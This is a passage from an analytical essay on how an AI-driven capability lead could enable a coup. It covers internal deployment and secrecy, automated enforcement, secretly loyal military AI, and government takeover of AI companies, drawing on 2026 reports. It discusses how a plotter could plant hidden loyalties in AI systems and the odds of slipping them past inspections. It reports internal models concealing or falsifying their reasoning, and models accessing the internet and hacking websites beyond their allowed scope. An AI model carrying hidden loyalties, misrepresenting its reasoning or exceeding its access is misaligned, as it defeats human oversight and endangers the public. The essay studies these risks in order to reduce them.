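The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but it often passed from one OpenAI model to another. Two of them, o1-mini and o1, kept OpenAI in front for 194 days in a row from September 2024. The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data imply that OpenAI also led for all but a few weeks between April 2025 and June 2026, often by margins too small to be statistically meaningful. The seven-week figure therefore measures how soon any developer, including the leader, releases a better model. It would tend to fall whenever progress sped up, and it is of little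 use for judging how far behind the rivals are.

Two recent releases give a better idea of how far the nearest rival lags in time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.3, on April 23, 2026. Anthropic effectively matched it 47 days later, on June 9, with Claude Fable 5, which scores 161.0. That delay amounts to about a 1.3-fold gap in effective compute at the recent pace, and about a 19-fold gap at ten times that pace.

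The best evidence on whether delays shrink as progress speeds up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that they were an average of three months behind the best closed models between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026. The delay rose slightly even though progress nearly doubled in speed, which would have cut the delay by almost half if the gap in capability had stayed the same. This suggests that followers stay a roughly constant time behind, in which case faster progress widens the capability gap.

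The evidence isn't strong, because the earlier period includes 18 months after the acceleration as well as the time before it. The four-month figure is also based on treating an open model as caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the average delay in 2026 is six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so the true delay may be longer.

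Chinese models have been further behind. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A seven-month delay is a gap of about 3.8 times at the recent pace of progress, and about 680,000 times at ten times that pace if nothing else changes. Faster progress widens the gap more when the delay is longer, so a fast takeoff would widen America's lead over China far more than one American company's lead over the next. That matters more for control of the world than for a coup in the United States, where the nearest rivals are only weeks behind and might help to expose or resist the plotters.

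All these delays are between released models, and Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their best models. If the leader used each model internally for six months before releasing it, while its rivals released theirs immediately, its real lead would be six months longer than the public scores suggest.

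## Secrecy and exclusive access to the strongest models

How far a leading company is ahead of the public depends partly on how long it uses its models internally before releasing them. Researchers call such use "internal deployment". In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the research organisation Apollo Research predicts that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and notes that OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. At the recent pace of progress, a six-month delay gives insiders a model with about 3.2 times the effective compute of the best public model. At ten times that pace, their model would have 100,000 times as much.

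This assumes that the delay stays the same. A faster pace or a larger lead might lengthen it, depending on what the company is trying to keep secret. A company can hide that a capability exists, restrict who may use it, or hide what it does with the capability. Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but described the model's abilities publicly. An executive could also plot in private with a model that anyone can buy, so that only the use is secret.

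### Reasons to hold a model back

The most defensible reason to restrict a model is that it is dangerous. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a little over 40 organisations. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic wanted the makers of critical software to fix such flaws before hackers could get a similarly capable model. The time this takes depends on how fast people can write, test and install patches. If AI progress becomes ten times faster and patching does not, the same period of restricted access would cover ten times as much progress.

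Even a company with entirely good motives has more reason to restrict access to a model when it is far ahead, because the restriction protects people only while nobody else offers the same capability. Anthropic expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months. If it had expected one the following week, its restriction would have achieved very little.

Companies also have self-interested reasons to keep their strongest models to themselves. Rivals can learn from a model's output, so a company that sells access to its best model helps them catch up. Chips used to serve customers are also unavailable for research. Once AI does most of the research, a company may gain more from a month of faster progress than from a month of sales.

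In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it doesn't sell but which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic offered to outsiders.

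Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't try to give Model 2 the general skills that customers want. If he is right, a company's lead in AI research could be larger than its lead on general benchmarks. But the research test is noisy. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on it, higher than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz also lists several possible motives for keeping the model internal, including danger, specialisation and a wish not to speed up others. Anthropic's disclosures don't show which of these mattered.

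### How soon strong models reached the public

Companies also need money, which they get by selling access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. Most restricted releases in 2026 came with at least a plan for wider access.

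| Model | First users | Wider access, as announced at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations, from April | A successor, Claude Fable 5, in June, with its riskiest abilities blocked |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Trusted testers, for its strongest cyber functions | The rest of the model, in September |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Vetted cybersecurity experts, from September 30 | After testing, with no date |
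| Unnamed mathematics model (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Planned, with no date |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Anthropic | None planned |

The delay for Mythos was short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. By late May, it was planning to offer models with comparable cybersecurity abilities to all its customers, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Fable 5 came out on June 9, 63 days after the Mythos announcement. At the recent pace of progress, that delay amounts to about a 1.5-fold gap in effective compute. At ten times that pace, the gap would be about 53-fold.

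These figures understate the delay, because Anthropic had the model before announcing it. They also treat Fable 5 as equivalent to what the insiders had. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners get Mythos 5 with those safeguards lifted. Ordinary customers therefore caught up quickly in writing and coding but not in hacking, which matters more to someone worried about a coup. The gap in hacking may last as long as the safeguards work.

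Google withheld Argon from the public but voluntarily gave the US government early access, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Early government access lets another institution check on Google, which makes it harder for an executive to have the model to himself. It does much less to protect against a president who wants to use such a model against his opponents.

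By November, some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They are anonymous and give no measurements, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of progress or a few years. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, which suggests that commercial pressure to release was still strong.

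Commercial pressure to sell access to the strongest models probably weakens in a fast takeoff. Revenue helps research mainly by buying chips, and factories could make few new ones before the takeoff was over. A company could still need revenue to rent existing chips or pay its bills, but the shorter the takeoff, the less it loses by neglecting customers until the takeoff ends.

### Hiding that a capability exists

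The public knew about all five models in the table. OpenAI has even used unreleased models to attract attention. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company published a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, found while evaluating an unreleased model. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model. A company that wants investors, recruits and scientific credit has good reasons to reveal a capability, and it can do so without letting anyone use the model.

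Such announcements still leave a lot out. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or the prompts it used. A month earlier, the company had claimed to have solved more than 100 open problems but did not identify them. The manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. They show that the model is good at mathematics, but not how good it is at breaking into computers or planning a political campaign.

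Sharing a model only with selected partners can also make its existence harder to hide. Anthropic had to tell about 50 organisations what Mythos Preview could do before they could use it to look for flaws. When a company keeps a model entirely to itself, by contrast, restricting access helps to hide it.

Employees are another obstacle to secrecy. Two dozen people were willing to talk to Mills. Companies can also reveal secrets by accident. The newsletter Natural 20 reports that a wrong setting at Anthropic exposed about 3,000 files, including a draft announcement of Mythos, before the model launched.

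How much protection this gives depends on the number of insiders and how long the secret has to last. The table shows, with invented numbers, the chance that nobody talks if each insider has a 1% chance of revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others.

| Number of insiders | Secret lasts a year | Secret lasts three months |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 47% |
| 20 | 82% | 95% |

Automated research reduces the number of people who know a secret, and a fast takeoff reduces how long they have to keep it. If an intelligence explosion does both, the chance of keeping the secret rises from 5% to 95%. These figures treat insiders as independent, but real insiders influence one another. If most of them are loyal to the same leader or afraid of the same lawyers, their silence is positively correlated, and the chance that all of them keep quiet is higher than these figures.

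Secrecy also slows down human researchers. People who can't discuss their work can't build on each other's results or catch each other's mistakes, so a project that divides its staff into isolated teams will probably fall behind a more open one. But this slowdown would shrink as AIs replaced human staff, because an executive could let a million AI researchers share everything with each other without telling any other person.

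*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most legal obligations begin when companies release a system, so a company can avoid scrutiny by not releasing its model. The testing organisation METR similarly criticised companies' own safety policies in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), because most of them focused on tests before public release. Some laws do apply before release. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

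Anthropic's risk reports, which revealed Model 2, are the best example of voluntary disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says they appear every three to six months. The August report came out 30 days after the period it covered. On that schedule, a capability that appears just after the cut-off can go unreported for four to seven months. In the bumpy scenario from the previous section, software improves a thousandfold in 3.6 months, so all of that improvement could happen between two reports.

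Reports also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Outsiders can underestimate such a model even when nobody is hiding anything, because the developer may be underestimating it too.

### Hiding how a model is used

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. The company therefore took one to three months to notice the incident and another 10 to 40 days to report it, so most of the delay probably came from not noticing.

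Anthropic has also been slow to notice problems. Mowshowitz recounts an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic found out only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that lasted eleven months.

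These accidents show that an AI company can fail for months to notice what its own systems are doing, even when nobody is covering it up. An executive giving secret instructions could also delete records or exempt himself from monitoring. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, perhaps arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal liability.

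Internal use is also unusually hard to inspect. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes, an AI system inside a company may be able to call on other AI systems, change the code they run on and start training runs that alter future models. No single check on its inputs or outputs would catch everything. Model 2, for example, helped generate data. If a company trains later models on data from a secretly loyal system, the loyalty could pass to them. Outsiders know Anthropic used Model 2 for this kind of work but can't see the individual instructions.

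One way to monitor an AI system is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version. If that is true, even an honest company would have trouble finding out what its systems were doing, and an outside auditor with weaker AI would have more trouble still.

Faster progress makes hidden use more dangerous even if companies notice it as quickly as they do now. About three months passed between the Medicare incident and OpenAI's report to the government. At ten times the recent pace, AI would advance as much in three months as it recently did in about two and a half years. Companies could use AI to search their records faster, but only if someone with the authority to order a search wants one.

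### Which kind of secrecy each coup mechanism needs

Speed and leads affect the three kinds of secrecy differently. The judgements in this table follow from the arguments above, and only the link between capability and restricted access has much direct evidence.

| Kind of secrecy | Effect of faster progress | Effect of a larger lead | Role in a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding that a capability exists | More likely, because reports and leaks have less time to appear | Unclear: there is more to hide, but also more to boast about | Helps exclusive access, by preventing opposition |
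| Restricting who may use it | More likely, because defences take time and sales matter less | More likely, because rivals don't offer the same capability | Needed for exclusive access; helps secret loyalties, by leaving auditors with weaker AI |
| Hiding how it is used | More likely, mainly because automation removes witnesses | Somewhat more likely, because outsiders have weaker tools | Needed for secret loyalties and for a secret robot army |

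Openly loyal military AI doesn't require restricted access, hidden capabilities or hidden use. Exclusive access requires restricted access by definition, but a plotter who has it may not need to hide much else. He could tell everyone that he has a very capable AI adviser, say that it is too dangerous to share, and use its advice to win elections and weaken the courts. Secret loyalties depend much more on hidden use. The public may know that a company has a powerful model, and may even be able to buy it, as long as nobody discovers whom it serves.

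The restricted releases of 2026 are therefore better evidence about exclusive access than about secret loyalties. In an invented example, a company with a large lead has a 90% chance of restricting its best model, but its chief executive has only a 20% chance of hiding how he uses it for long enough to plant secret loyalties. A forecaster who uses 90% for "secrecy" in her estimate of the secret-loyalties route will make it 4.5 times too high, and using 20% in her estimate for the plotter with the AI adviser will make that one 4.5 times too low.

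## Automated enforcement and the speed of physical deployment

A plotter needs people to carry out his orders, or machines that can replace them, however good his AI adviser is. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes how much the need for people has limited plotters and rulers.

For military coups, Davidson relies on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They may seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or gather the senior officers, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. If nobody objects, each officer who dislikes the plan may conclude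 that he is alone. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win this way, even if most of the others would have resisted had they known one another's views.

People can also refuse to cooperate after a regime has taken power. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. He needs help from officials and supporters, and has to offer them an ideology or at least an excuse. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect the same of their colleagues, so a president would struggle to get their help.

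Machines could remove this check during a coup and afterwards. A president with obedient drones could break up a protest that soldiers would have left alone, and could replace officials who resigned. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) adds that governments have also needed their citizens' taxes, which has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people, and Binder thinks full automation could put every government in that position.

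An army wouldn't have to be fully automated for this to matter. Davidson suggests that a plotter could seize power if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers could train the 90% to resist an unlawful seizure of power, but they would then have to decide how the systems should judge what is unlawful. Davidson points out that there is no neutral choice. Whoever automates an army determines in advance, perhaps unintentionally, what it will do when a president and the courts disagree.

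### Software first, robots later

A software-only explosion could speed up surveillance, censorship and administration almost immediately, because they run mostly on computers and data that governments already have. Forethought argues that loyal AI in government offices could help a leader watch and target opponents, and eventually complete an executive coup, before the army uses any AI. Chips would be a constraint at first, since those used to read citizens' messages couldn't also be used for research. But if software became a thousand times more efficient, a small share of the chips would be enough for a great deal of surveillance.

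Surveillance can identify dissidents, but police still have to arrest them. Replacing those police requires robots and the factories to build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "industrial explosion" for a rapid and sustained acceleration of industrial growth, which could begin once AI and robots can build more factories and robots without human labour. In 2025 the world was making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. New power plants and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months.

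*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which automated factories take two years to build an equal number of new ones. If three quarters of them build factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. Growth could be faster if construction isn't the bottleneck, because a robot that works around the clock might earn back its cost in under six months.

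Binder makes a more detailed estimate of how fast an economy with no human workers could copy itself, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. He assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so superintelligent engineers might achieve much faster growth.

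However, the automated economy would first have to be built, and machine tools for making robots are scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. But in the bumpy scenario described earlier, the leader stays at least 100-fold ahead for only about three months. A leader who waited for a large robot police force would probably lose this advantage before the force arrived.

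A smaller force might be ready sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a car weighs about ten times as much as a humanoid robot, and its figures imply that the world makes around 100 million cars a year. By weight, 1% of those cars would equal ten million robots. This suggests that raw materials wouldn't be the problem, though factories would need new tools and parts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also calculates that one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. Such drones could be used to threaten a parliament, but staffing a prison would still require people or larger robots.

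A usurper could therefore take power with a small automated force and keep the human police while he built more machines. The delay would make his first few years riskier, because the police could still turn against him, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the coup.

The correlation between an explosion and automated enforcement thus depends on what kind of enforcement a forecaster means and how long she allows for it. The numbers in the table are invented, including the 30% chance of an explosion. Its time periods start on the day AI can do all AI research, whether or not an explosion follows.

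| Enforcement | Chance after an explosion | Chance without one | Chance of both explosion and enforcement | Estimate if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, within one year | 70% | 30% | 21% | 12.6% |
| Physical, within one year | 15% | 10% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Physical, within five years | 60% | 20% | 18% | 9.6% |

With these numbers, treating physical enforcement as independent of an explosion causes only a modest error over one year but nearly halves the estimated joint probability over five years.

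### Hiding a loyalty in hundreds of systems

An AI company's executive would face another obstacle. Davidson told AXRP that a real automated military would probably have hundreds of specialised AI systems, each running different equipment and interacting in complicated ways, rather than robot soldiers replacing human soldiers one for one. He does not expect a company's general-purpose model to control every drone and vehicle directly. The company's secretly loyal AI would therefore have to help design the specialised systems so that it, or the executive, could control them or break into them later.

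Military contractors might have people or less capable AIs check the designs. The armed forces already worry that China will try to seize control of their equipment, and the same precautions could expose a domestic plot. Davidson doesn't know how hard such a plot would be to carry out, but thinks it might be impossible. He also thinks it would be hard to predict whether the plot would work, which could discourage a plotter.

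The plotter is more likely to escape discovery if he compromises fewer systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each compromised system has a 90% chance of passing inspection, that the inspections are independent, and that one discovery exposes the whole plot. His chance of escaping discovery is 35% with ten systems and 0.003% with a hundred. If 10% of the force is enough, he has good reason not to attempt all of it. If every inspector uses the same faulty tool, the inspections aren't independent, and his chances are higher than in this example.

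Slow deployment also makes a secret loyalty harder to hide, because it has to go undetected while armies buy and test their equipment. Davidson imagines somebody inventing a new test five years after a model's training and running it on a stored copy. If the chance of discovery is 20% a year (another invented number), the loyalty has a 95% chance of staying secret for three months but only a 41% chance of staying secret for four years. Secrecy and physical enforcement are negatively linked in this case. A forecaster who imagines an executive planting a loyalty during a three-month intelligence explosion should use the 41% figure if the army needs four more years to adopt the weapons.

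Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup, and suggests this is because it would need soldiers to operate them and would have to collude with the other suppliers. Autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers, and a large capability lead could remove the need to collude by leaving the armed forces with one AI supplier. With two suppliers, one company's AI could control a robot while the other company's AI had the power to shut it down, so a plotter would need to compromise both.

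A president who openly demands loyal machines faces political obstacles instead of these difficulties. He can tell the contractors what he wants, and nobody has to hide anything from the inspectors.

### Adoption before or during a takeoff

Rivalry between countries is a common cause of several of these risk factors. Fear of falling behind can push companies to automate research and armies to buy autonomous weapons before testing them properly. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious, but thinks they could still rush.

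Such a rush could help the head of state described earlier, who uses tension with a rival power to demand military robots that obey him. Davidson imagines him pointing out that drones have never checked whether orders are legal. His plan doesn't require a superhuman strategist or a software explosion. If rivalry also makes a software explosion more likely, the explosion and the loyal robots will tend to occur together even though neither causes the other.

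Slower adoption would give legislators time to write rules. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Slower adoption would also give testers more time to find hidden loyalties in the AI systems and officers more time to learn how the machines behave.

But slow adoption also means that the machines may already be in place when a takeoff begins. The time needed to build factories would then offer no protection, because a plotter could use or hack the army's existing robots. If a takeoff began in 2028, armies and police forces would still consist mostly of people, but by 2040 machines might do most of the work. A later takeoff could therefore be more dangerous in this respect, unless safeguards had improved as fast as the weapons. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster might put the chance that automated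 enforcement is in place at 10% for the earlier takeoff and 60% for the later one. If she used the average for both, she would overestimate the danger from an early takeoff and underestimate the danger from a late one.

### When different countries lead in software and industry

The country with the best AI may not have the most robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to build general AI and still achieve industrial dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons authoritarian states might industrialise faster. They can reinvest more of their output instead of letting people consume it, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

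By Binder's figures, an automated economy that reinvests everything doubles about once a year, while one that reinvests half doubles every 20 months. If both start at the same size, the first is four times as large after five years. A two-year head start would give the same advantage if both economies doubled yearly. But Binder expects competition to push most countries towards high reinvestment, which would narrow the gap.

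If one country leads in software and another in industry, a forecaster can't multiply worldwide probabilities to estimate the chance that a single country has both a software explosion and robot police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A has a 40% chance of a software explosion and a 20% chance of robot police, while country B has a 10% chance of an explosion and a 60% chance of robot police. If all four events are independent, there is a 46% chance of an explosion somewhere and a 68% chance of robot police somewhere. Multiplying these two figures gives 31%, but the chance that at least one country has both is 13.5%.

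Country B is still at risk, because its ruler may need only robots to make his position permanent. Davidson thinks countries such as China and Russia are at high risk of an AI-enabled executive coup because their leaders have already taken most of the steps. The separation mainly lowers the chance of power concentration through routes that require one actor to control both superhuman AI and a large automated force.

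### Disputes over military use in 2026

The AI that governments had adopted by 2026 fits the expectation that software comes first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI was already in use for video surveillance in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) that the US Department of War (the Department of Defense) and other security agencies used Claude extensively. His examples were intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, which are all desk work.

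Anthropic's contracts prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two uses that bear directly on automated enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

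Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, held that the government should have the final say over how it uses the technology, according to an anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei partly agreed. According to Fortune (2026), he accepted that private companies can't keep deciding such questions in the long run, and he said that Congress must set limits. He considered current AI too unpredictable for fully autonomous weapons but did not oppose them on principle.

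A clause that allows every lawful use excludes only what the law prohibits, so it might not exclude a robot army loyal to the president. Davidson believes the American Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its text would prohibit such an army.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the two designations of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

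The September ruling matters here because it concerned refusals by the AI as well as by the company. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and of Anthropic objecting that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Department feared that people might die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that Claude's training could count as a risk even if Anthropic could not alter the model after delivery.

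An army has good reason to avoid a weapon that might stop working in battle. But an AI system that can refuse an illegal order is the closest substitute for a soldier who can refuse one. The ruling lets the Department exclude a supplier whose model might refuse, which gives other suppliers a commercial reason to build models that refuse less often. It doesn't force companies to remove refusals of illegal orders, and it doesn't allow the Department to give such orders.

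One company's refusal stops a government only if the other suppliers also refuse or have nothing good enough to offer. Anthropic's refusal would have hindered the Department more if Claude had been a year ahead of every competitor. So a large lead could delay automated enforcement if the leading company insists on limits, and speed it up if it is willing to sell without them. A government that depended on a single unwilling supplier would also have a stronger motive to take control of that supplier.

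## Government action and company pauses after visible capability jumps

A government may also want to take control of an AI company because the company's systems have become alarmingly capable. The main argument that some risk factors make others less likely rests on this possibility. If a company suddenly demonstrates a dangerous new ability, governments, rivals and voters might regulate it, press it to pause, sabotage it or take it over. Any of these could end the company's lead before anyone had used that lead. In that case, a fast takeoff would make a lasting lead less likely.

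### Takeover, sabotage and gradual control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected officials to pay little attention to AI until its abilities were impossible to ignore, and then to change their minds very quickly, as they did about COVID-19 in early 2020. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence. The companies might still formally exist but work under government direction, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. He thought no start-up could be trusted with a technology that would determine the military balance.

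In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the interference to come from abroad. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival, so it will try to stop the project. It might begin with espionage, move to cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. Since every major power can do this, none can safely race ahead. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

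Cheng and Katzke (2024) think the US government is unlikely to seize AI companies outright. In *Soft Nationalization*, they expect it to tighten its control gradually as AI becomes more important to national security, using tools such as export controls, security requirements and government contracts. No single alarming event has to trigger this kind of control, and some of it is informal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors of chipmaker Nvidia that month to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned. The board had said it did not intend to bring him back, but it did so within a week.

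In each version a leading company loses some of its freedom, but the effect on power concentration differs. If deterrence by sabotage works, no country gets far ahead. Aschenbrenner wants his government project to keep the United States ahead of China, so it would turn a company's lead into a national one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose such a project partly because rivals would notice and try to sabotage it.

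### Four steps from a jump to a lost lead

A capability jump can reduce the concentration of power only if outsiders notice it, understand it and act while the lead can still be undone. Their action must also spread power rather than just move it to someone else.

A capability jump is easy to notice when a company advertises its new model, but hard to notice when the company keeps the model to itself, since reports on internal models can arrive months late. A software-only explosion would be even harder for foreign governments to detect, because satellite photographs would show no new construction. The threat of sabotage therefore works best as a deterrent against projects that need enormous new data centres, and it also gives every leading project a reason to hide its progress. It may make large leads rarer but the remaining ones more secret, in which case a forecaster who considers only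 the first effect would underestimate the risk.

People can also raise alarms about a capability jump before anyone has confirmed it. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, while working with Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the following week Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving, and a member of Congress called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Nobody had yet verified the proof. If it turns out to be wrong, officials may take the next warning less seriously.

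Rapid AI progress interferes most with acting in time. In the bumpy scenario described earlier, the leader is more than 100-fold ahead for only about three months, so a response that takes a year would come long after that period. An early response may not last either. Davidson told AXRP that opponents of the man who became Venezuela's autocrat once had him in jail, but he got out and won an election.

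The table gives invented probabilities for a slow, public jump and a fast, secret one. Each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Slow and public | Fast and secret |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders notice the jump | 90% | 40% |
| They understand what it means | 70% | 60% |
| They act in time | 50% | 15% |
| Their action spreads power | 40% | 40% |
| All four | 13% | 1.4% |

If a jump would otherwise produce a lasting lead 60% of the time, government action and company pauses would reduce that to about 52% in the slow case and 59% in the fast one. They have almost no effect when progress is fast and secret, which is when a lead is most dangerous. A forecaster who applies the same average correction to every scenario will overestimate the risk in slow takeoffs and underestimate it in fast ones. The true effect could be larger, because these figures leave out safeguards that don't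 depend on anyone noticing a jump, such as an existing law that requires outside tests of internal models.

### Nationalization and who ends up in control

A government takeover of the leading company ends that company's lead, but somebody still controls its AI. If the takeover merges several companies, no one else in the country has AI capable enough to act as a check on the merged project.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) considers the effects of merging Western AGI projects into one. A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another, but it might provoke China to race harder. Government security might protect the technology better, but a single national project would attract more determined spies. Forethought found the overall effect on both racing and security unclear. It was more confident that one project would concentrate power, because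 fewer people would control the strongest AI and other projects could no longer act as a counterweight. It therefore tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake.

This argument depends on the likely form of a central project, and a better form might change the conclusion. Davidson thinks a well-designed central project could improve on the present situation, but that several regulated projects would be better still. Several projects can use AI of similar strength to inspect one another's models. Some designs would also spread control among countries. According to Inc. Russia, retelling a report in The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described three possible futures in a talk to his staff. One had an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. In another, a merged project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would supply AI to its member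 countries. In the last, a single developer with self-improving AI would become so rich that it stopped letting anyone else have computing power.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks a jump carries a 10% risk of power concentration if the government does nothing, 5% if it regulates several companies, and 25% if it creates one classified project that answers only to the president. If she considers the two kinds of action equally likely, government action raises the risk to 15% on average. If the central project had good internal checks and carried an 8% risk, action would lower the average to 6.5%. The government is equally certain to end the company's lead in both cases, so she cannot decide whether to raise or lower her estimate from the probability of intervention alone.

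By 2026, people were publicly debating whether to nationalize AI companies. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in June, the R Street Institute argued that people call for political control in every major technological revolution. Ackerman (2026) later argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that such a dangerous technology could not be left to oligarchs. Someone worried about power concentration can agree with Ackerman about the present owners and still doubt that the government would be a safer owner.

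### Why the US government stopped Claude Fable 5

The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The letter arrived on June 12, three days after the models launched, and also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality.

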